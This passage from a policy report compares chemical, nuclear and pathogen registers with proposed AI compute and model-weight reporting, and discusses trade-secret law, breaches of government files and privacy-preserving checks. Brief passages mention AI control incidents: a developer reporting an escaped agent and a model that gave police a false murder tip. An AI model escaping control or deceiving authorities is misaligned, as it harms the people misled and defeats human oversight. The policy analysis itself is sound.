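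This is the best evidence that the programme improved security, and the improvement came from the inspections. Inspectors used the declarations to identify which few thousand of about 40,000 sites to visit. Nobody measured how much safer the sites became. GAO criticised the department in 2018 for not measuring whether its inspections reduced a site's vulnerability, and no one has published an estimate of how many attacks the programme prevented.

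The information also failed to reach some people who needed it. GAO interviewed 15 local emergency planning committees, whose areas contained 373 high-risk sites. Officials from 13 of the committees had no access to the department's data on those sites through the system meant to share it.

### The lapse of July 2023

Congress had always given CFATS a time limit. In July 2023, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). On 26 July, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the extension by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The programme's legal authority ended two days later.

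Paul's reasons appear in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). He argued that companies would protect their plants anyway to safeguard their investment and satisfy their insurers, that the rules kept small competitors out, and that the responsible committee had held no hearing on whether the programme worked. He offered to let the programme continue if the Senate also passed his bill to check new laws for duplication, but Peters refused to link the two.

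Paul had a point about the lack of evidence, but a company protecting its own investment has little reason to consider its neighbours' losses. Companies also can't check their staff against the government's terrorist watchlist without the government's help. Dow, BASF and several trade associations supported renewal. Paul thought large companies liked regulation because it burdened smaller rivals, though they may also have wanted to keep the watchlist checks.

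CISA had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist. Murray estimated that companies gave about 36,000 workers access without a check in the four months after the lapse, and thought CISA would probably have identified a suspect among them. At the earlier rate, checking them would have produced about one match. Being on the watchlist doesn't prove that someone is plotting an attack, but the checks cost only about $500,000 a year.

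CFATS was still not in force in September 2026, when GAO published *Chemical Security*. CISA could no longer require companies to declare their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. It still offered voluntary help, but had cut most site visits. Its chemical security staff had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary watchlist checks, but the Department of Homeland Security disagreed.

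Researchers could have used the lapse to learn what compulsory declarations achieve, by comparing the same sites before and after July 2023. But CISA had not assessed the effects, and GAO found that the old inspection data were no longer reliable enough to use. The files were still a target, and in January 2024 a hacker broke into the system that held them.

Companies told GAO that they had also lost the chance to talk informally and openly about their weaknesses with CISA staff they knew, without fear of punishment. A compulsory programme can therefore encourage candour if the inspectors are competent and stay in their jobs.

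### Accounting for nuclear material

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies to hold plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, which has an unusually high share of uranium-235, an isotope that sustains a chain reaction. According to the NRC's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002), its strictest category starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. Uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent never rises above the lowest category, because nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further.

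Every licensee records what it receives, uses, transfers and throws away, and reports its stocks to the NRC. Both the sender and the recipient report a shipment, so officials can compare the two accounts. The company also has to count what it physically has. It then calculates the inventory difference:

inventory difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 300 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 1,000 and ships 900. It should have 400 left. If staff find 396, the difference is 4 kilograms.

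That does not prove a theft, because factories measure powders, liquids and scrap imperfectly. For factories that use low-enriched uranium, the rule reproduced by FindLaw requires a count at least once a year, with twice the standard error below 9 kilograms or 0.25 per cent of the active inventory, whichever is greater. At the example factory, a loss of 4 kilograms could fall within ordinary error. A patient thief could exploit this, so factories need guards, seals and access controls as well as accounts.

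The company has 60 days from the start of the count to reconcile its records. Factories with material suitable for weapons face tighter rules, including more frequent tests in which any discrepancy that reaches an alarm threshold triggers a response. All licensees must tell the NRC about a loss or theft.

Mistakes can still go unnoticed for a long time. The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut last recorded two of its spent fuel rods around 1980, but their loss went undiscovered until 2000, when somebody compared the plant's records with the contents of its storage pool. Investigators concluded that the rods had probably gone to a waste site by mistake, and the NRC fined the owner $288,000.

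### Registering dangerous pathogens

Laboratories that want to keep certain germs and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run jointly. They declare which agents they hold, where they keep them and who has access. The FBI checks the people named, and the programme denied access to 18 of them in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025). Between 200 and 250 organisations have been registered in recent years, and the programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024. With so few organisations registered, inspectors can visit often, and they could do the same with a small number of AI developers.

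A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. HHS and USDA, the two departments in charge, told Congress they had received 83 such reports between February 2003 and the end of 2006. They investigated the reports with the FBI. Laboratories therefore do report problems, but the count excludes any they missed.

Counting works poorly for germs because they multiply. A thief could take a sample from a vial without changing the number of vials, then grow more elsewhere. In 2009, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that counting vials was unreliable and gave a false sense of security. It recommended recording which agents a laboratory has, where they are, who has access to them and what they are for.

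A register also can't include materials that their holders have forgotten. In July 2014, staff clearing a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found vials of smallpox that apparently dated from the 1950s. In a January 2024 Federal Register notice, officials proposed adding requirements for reporting such discoveries.

### Comparing clusters and model weights with these materials

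| Feature | Chemicals | Nuclear material | Pathogens | AI clusters | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials count it? | Yes | Yes, within measurement error | Poorly | Yes, by chip | Only the copies they know about |
| Does quantity track danger? | Fairly well for each chemical | Well, once enrichment is known | Hardly at all | Loosely | No |
| How fast does the danger change? | Slowly | Very slowly | A sample can multiply in days | Quickly, as training methods improve | Whenever the developer updates the model |
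| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, perfectly |
| Who holds it? | About 3,200 high-risk sites in 2023 | Very few companies in the strictest category | 200 to 250 organisations | At most 15 companies expected under the 2024 proposal | Developers and their hosts, or anyone if published |
| Can inspectors verify a declaration? | Mostly, by looking | Mostly, by measuring | They can check known stocks and access | They can check the hardware, but not easily its use | They can check known copies and access |

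A register could work for computing clusters for the same reasons it works for chemicals and nuclear material. Clusters are large, and inspectors can count the chips. The seller and buyer could both report each sale, as with nuclear shipments, so a missing chip would leave a gap in the records.

AI clusters differ most from nuclear and chemical sites in how the danger changes. A cluster can produce a better model next year with the same chips, whereas stored uranium does not become more enriched. The Department of Homeland Security did not revise its list of chemicals between 2007 and July 2018, and the list remained usable. A compute threshold left unchanged for that long would soon bear little relation to what companies could build. Deadlines for declarations would also have to be shorter, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete two training runs of 10²⁶ operations in the 60 days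 that a chemical company had to declare a new substance.

Nuclear-style accounting would not detect the theft of model weights by copying, because the original stays in place and the inventory difference is zero. Weights are more like pathogens than nuclear material, and the National Academies' advice fits them well. A useful declaration would list where the weights are, who can access them and who has recently done so. Inspectors could then test the access controls, for instance by trying to copy a harmless marked file of the same size.

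None of these programmes is a good guide to finding poisoned training data, because a chemist can test what is in a tank, but no test reliably shows that an AI model is free of backdoors.

### The arguments for and against transferring the model

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argued that governments can monitor computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, they wrote, but advanced AI needs large numbers of physical chips, which officials can detect and count. Very few companies can make those chips, so governments can track them from the factory.

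The chemical programme's record strengthens one part of this case, because its greatest difficulties came from having too few officials for tens of thousands of sites. At CISA's pace of 160 inspections a month, inspectors could have visited all 15 AI companies that the 2024 proposal was expected to cover in about three days. An AI site would take much longer to examine than a chemical depot, but even if each took 20 times as long, inspectors could finish in two months. This advantage would shrink if governments adopted Rahman's proposal to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s.

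Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a strong case against borrowing from nuclear policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that governments can't keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because the knowledge needed to build it is widespread and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. They added that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, where one failure could do great damage. They preferred strengthening the systems that attackers target. The capable Claude models fell below the American threshold, which supports their doubts about fixed limits.

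Their argument is strongest against rules that decide who may build or possess a model. A rule that only requires declarations would not stop anyone from training one, and it could help officials find the companies whose security most needs testing, even if capable models later become common. But officials would still have to do the testing, and the chemical programme collected declarations for its first six years before it checked whether any site was following its approved plan. If an AI register took as long, the models it was meant to protect would be obsolete before the first inspection.

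## Confidentiality, trade secrets and the safety of government files

A chemical company can tell the government how much ammonia it stores without revealing anything useful to a rival, but an AI developer's report may contain methods that a competitor would pay for and weaknesses that a spy could exploit. The damage from a leak depends on which details get out and who obtains them.

In its comments on the Department of Commerce's September 2024 proposal, MIRI (2024), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggested three levels of secrecy. The highest would cover unpublished training techniques, the locations of model weights and cybersecurity details. The middle level would cover test results, which officials could share with selected agencies but not the public. The lowest would cover information that would do little harm if it leaked.

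The table below gives a rough ranking that treats competitors and attackers separately, because they want different things.

| Information in a report | Value to a competitor | Value to an attacker | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired security weaknesses | Low | Very high | They show a thief or saboteur where to get in |
| Training methods | Very high | High for a state building its own models | A rival can copy an idea, and the developer can't take it back |
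| Location of weights and who can reach them | Low | High | A spy learns which building to enter or which employee to recruit |
| Results of dangerous-ability tests | Medium | Medium | They show which model is worth stealing |
| Customers' identities | High for a rival cloud provider | Medium | A rival can approach the customers, and a spy can choose among them |
| Training dates and plans | High for a few months | Medium | A rival can time its own release, and a thief learns when a new model will exist |
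| Model size and computing used | Medium | Low | They suggest how much a developer spends and how efficiently it trains |
| Site locations | Low | Low for hackers, higher for a physical attack | Large data centres are hard to hide anyway |

Some of these secrets lose their value sooner than others. A training date is worth little once the model is on sale, as are details of a weakness once the company has fixed it, but a training method may stay valuable for years.

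Combining details that look harmless on their own can also be dangerous. MIRI wanted officials to ask how each developer divides its staff into teams, who can see its most sensitive information, and which of those people had recently left. A foreign intelligence service could use the answers to decide whom to recruit. MIRI recognised that a leak would be a serious liability, but argued that the information's sensitivity should not excuse insufficient reporting.

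### Comments on the reporting rule

Trade groups wanted the government to collect less information, and less often. CCIA (2024), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, asked for one or two reports a year instead of four, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. SIIA (2024), a software and information industry group, also wanted at most two reports a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted one.

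All three said that the bureau's estimate of 333 hours a year per company was too low, but none gave its own figure. The Chamber said that computing managers, model testers, sales forecasters and lawyers would have to contribute. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) argued instead that compliance would cost very little compared with building such models. Even if the true burden were ten times the estimate, it would occupy fewer than two full-time employees at each company.

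The groups' objections about secrecy were stronger. The bureau planned to receive notices by email. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately fails if an intruder can read the inbox. SIIA wanted officials to keep the reports in an isolated system with strict limits on access and copying. CCIA asked the bureau to publish its security procedures and collect only what it needed.

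Supporters of the rule also worried about the security of email. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) called the proposal valuable, but recommended end-to-end encryption, defences against phishing, and guidelines on which other officials could see the reports. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. The bureau could have adopted these changes and still collected all the information it wanted.

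Other commenters thought the government should learn more. MIRI wanted companies to report an unplanned large training run promptly, for example within a week. It also wanted them to identify customers who bought significant amounts of computing but stayed below the threshold, since they might be avoiding the rule. Chaudhry (2024) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, proposed a chip registry and a confidential channel for employees. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary channel for staff and third parties. Employees could reveal what a company had left out of its reports, but the government's files would then also contain their names and accusations.

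Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked what the rule would mean for volunteers on open-source AI projects, who may not know who started a project or what its other members plan. Mozilla also wanted the bureau to share what it learned about threats with AI companies and open-source developers. That would give them some benefit in return for the risk of handing over secrets.

### Cloud customers and the Stored Communications Act

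The know-your-customer proposal of January 2024 raised a different problem, because cloud providers would have reported their customers' information. The proposal drew 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some commenters feared that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks.

The main legal objection was to the duty to report foreign customers who trained large models. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects customer records held by online services. Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that it forbids the reports the rule would have required. Litt had been the chief lawyer for the director of national intelligence, and Salgado had handled law enforcement matters at Google.

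Their argument starts from the Act's definition of a "remote computing service", which closely matches the proposal's definition of a cloud provider. Such a service may not give the government customer records without legal process, the customer's consent or a narrow exception such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. BSA (2024), a software trade group, described the kinds of legal process:

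- a subpoena for basic details such as a name, address and means of payment;
- a court order for other records about the customer;
- a warrant for the contents of communications.

The bureau would have required providers to report foreign customers' large training runs without any of these. It relied on emergency economic powers that Congress granted in the 1970s, but a general law does not normally override a later, more specific one. Salgado and Litt noted that the proposal did not mention the conflict.

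The Act's exception for consent might permit disclosure. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, thought the exception did not apply, but a provider could ask foreign customers to agree to disclosure when they open an account. A court might still reject that consent if the government had in effect ordered it.

BSA proposed that foreign customers report their own large training runs to the American government, with the provider checking only that they had done so. This would avoid the legal conflict and place the reporting duty on the company that knows the details of the training. A customer could understate its work, but the provider could compare the declaration with the number of chips it had rented out and refuse service if the two didn't match.

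The Act does not prevent developers from reporting on themselves, so this objection did not affect the September proposal. The Act also does not stop the government from requiring providers to keep records. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepted this, but warned that the records would attract the kind of hackers the rule was meant to catch. Many customers would have to show a passport or green card to prove that they were American, and providers might keep copies in case of an audit. The group wanted providers to destroy this evidence promptly after checking it.

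BSA wanted providers to keep customer records for at most 90 days instead of the proposed two years. That would leave less to steal, but several of the intrusions described earlier went unnoticed for three months or more, so a hacker's records could be deleted before anyone looked for them. BSA also opposed the proposed criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Those penalties would give providers a strong reason to keep every document.

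The large cloud companies objected too. In *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, Friedman (2024) reported that Microsoft wanted to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and that Amazon Web Services raised security issues. NetChoice (2024), an internet trade group, said that the reporting requirements for large models could discourage experimentation.

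### Legal protection in the United States

The bureau would have treated developers' answers as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as the law firm Locke Lord (2024) explained. An official who wilfully disclosed them could be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. Pratt's Government Contracting Law Report (2024) gives the same maximum penalties for a company that fails to report.

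Section 705 has a large exception that lets the president release the information after deciding that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. The section also sets no standard for storing the information safely, and has few rules on how officials may use it inside the government.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority, which another law or a valid regulation can provide. Those convicted lose their jobs. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company can't sue directly under the Act, but it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information unlawfully.

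The trade groups also asked for an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. The Act already exempts confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court widened that protection in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. Lower courts had protected such figures only if their release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

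Reports on AI training would fit this description well, so competitors would be unlikely to obtain them through a records request. But the Court did not decide whether information stays confidential if the government hasn't promised to keep it private, so a written assurance would still help. A company also can't claim information is private after publishing it.

The 2002 law on protected critical infrastructure information goes further. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to protect information it submits about the security of critical infrastructure. Officials must then withhold the information from records requests, and if the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Officials may use it for other purposes only in limited cases, such as a criminal investigation.

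This protection covers only information that companies give voluntarily, so it would not cover a compulsory quarterly report on training runs. It would apply if a developer chose to tell CISA about a near miss under the October 2026 practices, although a report sent only to NIST or the NSA might not qualify.

A company might also demand payment if the government revealed its secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government must pay for taking them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell pesticides. The result depended on what the law had promised at the time:

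- Before October 1972, the law gave no clear promise of secrecy, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Disclosing those data could therefore be a taking that required compensation.
- After that, the law told companies how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products.

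A developer that reported under a promise of secrecy would have a reasonable claim if officials later published its training methods. The government could try to avoid such claims by not promising secrecy, but a developer that only has to report gets no permit in exchange for its information. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. A developer could argue the same about the right to train a model.

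These protections mostly deal with officials who disclose information on purpose and do little about hackers. A company whose secret was stolen from government files probably couldn't get compensation under *Monsanto* either, because the thief, rather than the government, would have taken the secret.

### The European secrecy duty

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78 also covers the documents that developers of the most capable models give the AI Office.

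American secrecy laws contain no comparable set of duties. However, the European authorities decide for themselves what information they need and when they have finished with it, and the Act sets no deadline in days or months. It also lets them share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable agreements. A developer that answered the Commission's questions in October 2026 therefore has a legal right to have its answers handled carefully, but can't easily tell how long they will stay on file.

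### Breaches of government files

An attack in 2024 on the American chemical programme tested these promises. Between 23 and 26 January, an intruder got into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the online system in which companies had declared their chemicals, through an Ivanti remote-access device. The intruder installed a web shell, a small program for running commands remotely. Four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same type of device.

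The system held lists of chemicals, assessments of weaknesses, site security plans, and details of workers whom the government had checked against its terrorist watchlist. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied any of this or moved beyond the Ivanti device. The files were encrypted, and the intruder did not have access to the keys. But CISA could not rule out that the intruder had accessed the information, and treated the attack as a major incident because it might have affected more than 100,000 people.

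CISA took the system offline, and this was reported in March. The agency sent formal notices to companies in June, about five months after the attack. It had no contact details for many of the workers, so it asked their employers to notify them. By then, companies had not had to file declarations for nearly a year, but the government still had their old files.

Encryption may have prevented a much worse result, so the case supports strong technical protection as much as collecting less information. It also shows that expertise is not enough, since CISA was breached even though it advises the rest of the government on such attacks.

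In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed that AI developers send it their training plans by email, although Chinese hackers had broken into its email the year before. In May and June 2023, the hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read messages at 22 organisations, including those of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The department could have done little to stop them, because the failure was Microsoft's.

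In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack on its systems in which hackers had accessed documents from Pfizer and BioNTech about their Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the stolen material appeared online the next month, and the agency said the hackers had altered some of it in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone who stole reports on AI safety could also alter them, for example by forging a test result to embarrass a developer.

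The 2026 order on AI could create a similar target for hackers. The Congressional Research Service warned that the order's plans would concentrate "possibly sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems". The order provides for cybersecurity and protection against disloyal insiders when developers share models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

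Companies already lose secrets, so a government file adds to an existing risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of 15 developers has a 5 per cent chance every year of losing the description of its defences. A government office that holds copies of all 15 also has a 5 per cent chance of losing them, independently of the companies. Each developer's yearly risk would nearly double, from 5 to 9.75 per cent. The chance that one attacker obtains all 15 descriptions in a single theft would rise from practically zero to 5 per cent.

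### Use of reports for other purposes

Companies also worry about what officials might do with the information. Pratt's expected the 2024 reports to help the bureau decide whether to impose further licensing controls on AI. A developer that honestly described a powerful new model could therefore have given the bureau a reason to restrict sales of that model abroad.

Using a company's security report to regulate it is not necessarily an abuse. If a report shows that a model can break into banks, the public would want officials to act on it. But a company is likely to answer officials more cautiously if the same report can lead to help, an export restriction or a fine. Voluntary access under the 2026 order raises this problem too. The administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and a developer that shares such a model gives officials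 the evidence they need to order another suspension.

Government contracts create another conflict. Hoefer reported that the under secretary of war for research and engineering is designing the new federal channel for reporting incidents. His department buys AI from the companies that would use the channel. A developer might fear that it would lose a contract by reporting honestly, or that officials would use a confidential weakness to bargain for better terms. A buyer has good reason to know about a serious weakness in a product, but it could ask for that information in the contract, so that the supplier knows beforehand who will see it.

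The fear of surveillance is more about customers than developers. Records collected to find hackers could also show officials which journalists, foreign businesses or political groups rent computing, and when they log in. The Stored Communications Act normally requires officials to use legal process to get those records, a step that automatic reports would remove.

Secrecy laws can also change after people hand over their information. In 1942, Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war effort. Margo Anderson, a historian, and William Seltzer, a statistician, found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington. A legal limit on how the government may use information is much stronger than an official's assurance, but only information the government never collected or has deleted is safe from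 a later change in the law.

Morrison Foerster notes that the 2026 order calls for limits on both disclosure and the government's use of the models it receives. The limits on use would be more convincing if they named the forbidden uses and gave companies a way to enforce the limits. A president could also revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's AI order in 2025.

### Candid incident reports and lawsuits

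A candid incident report can help people who sue the company involved. After a data breach at Capital One, customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give them a report on the breach's causes by the security company Mandiant. The bank argued that its lawyers had commissioned the report for the lawsuit. The court decided that the bank would have wanted a similar report even without the lawsuit, and the bank had already given copies to four regulators.

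Companies can respond to such decisions by asking investigators to write less down. But if the law protected companies from all consequences, they would have less reason to prevent incidents, and victims would have to pay for harm they did not cause.

In CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incident reports, Congress compromised by limiting how a company's report can be used against it while leaving the company responsible for the incident. Regulators generally will not be able to take enforcement action based only on a report to CISA. Courts cannot admit the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. Victims of the incident can still sue and demand the company's original logs.

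This protection would not help with most control incidents, because CIRCIA's proposed rule does not cover them. A developer that reports an escaped agent to the Super Intelligence Force has to rely on the government's goodwill. Congress could extend the same terms to reports about AI agents, with exceptions for deliberate lies and for crimes. It should also state that secrecy must not delay notice to victims. According to Hoefer, Philadelphia's police criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report its model's false murder tip.

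Another model is American aviation, where pilots have since 1976 been able to report mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise them. NASA removes the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA waives many penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Removing names would work less well in AI, because only a few companies run such powerful agents and readers could often guess which one was involved. It would be easier to copy the practice of sending reports to a separate agency.

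### Ways to check without collecting secrets

The government can often answer its question without keeping the underlying secret.

| Remedy | What the government can check | What it hides from the government | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Whether a company meets a standard or passes a test | Training methods and detailed descriptions of defences | Officials may miss a problem they did not ask about |
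| Aggregated figures | Growth and spending across the industry | Each company's figures | They can't identify a careless company |
| Records kept at the company | Particular details, when officials have a reason to ask | Everything else | The company could alter or lose the records |
| Outside auditors | Whether defences work in practice | The evidence behind the auditors' findings | Auditors may be too close to the company or leak its secrets |
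| Cryptographic proofs | One precisely defined fact, such as whether a file has changed | The data behind the proof | Complex proofs are too slow for large models, and false data can produce a valid proof |
| Deletion dates | Everything, until the date arrives | Old information, afterwards | They don't help if a thief comes first |

Officials can begin by deciding how they would use each piece of information they request. To choose which developer needs help first, they need to know how well each developer's defences perform, but they do not need a plan of its network. They would learn more from the share of planted changes that staff catch in a mock attack than from a long description of the company's procedures, and that figure would be much less useful to a thief.

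Aggregated figures suit questions about the whole industry, such as the bureau's 2024 question about how much AI capacity American defence companies could draw on. But when few companies report, a total can reveal an individual company's figures. If only two companies have large clusters in a region, each can subtract its own chips from the published total to learn how many the other has. To prevent this, officials would have to combine figures from more companies or publish only a range.

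Leaving records of customers' identities with the company works well because investigators usually need only a few accounts out of many thousands. It also means that a judge or other authority must still approve each request. To discourage tampering, a company could regularly deposit digital fingerprints of its logs with an outside body, as it could with its datasets.

Outside auditors can examine far more material than officials would want to store. They might inspect a company's logs and weights on its premises, then report only the result and how they reached it. METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI showed both the value of such access and the problem of letting the company set the limits. A regulator could choose the auditors, have the company pay them through a common fund, and require them to report serious dangers directly. Auditors would still need strong security of their own.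 In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview through a system for Anthropic's outside vendors.

In principle, cryptography could remove the need to trust an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer might prove that it trained a model on a certain dataset while keeping both secret. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such proofs for a small image-recognition model with 10 million weights. Producing one took about 15 minutes per training step. A large language model has thousands of times as many weights and needs many thousands of steps. Proofs of simpler facts are much closer to practical use. A proof about computing would also depend on accurate readings from the chips, so it would need tamper-resistant counters, which do not yet exist.

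Officials could set deletion dates according to how long each secret stays sensitive. They could delete a training plan once the model is on sale, and the description of a weakness once an inspector has confirmed the repair. They could remove details that would help an attacker from incident reports and keep the rest for longer, because patterns may take years to appear. If Congress had required CISA to delete the chemical companies' files within 90 days of the programme's lapse in July 2023, the files would have been gone about three months before the intruder arrived. However, CISA would have had to collect the information again if Congress had revived the programme.
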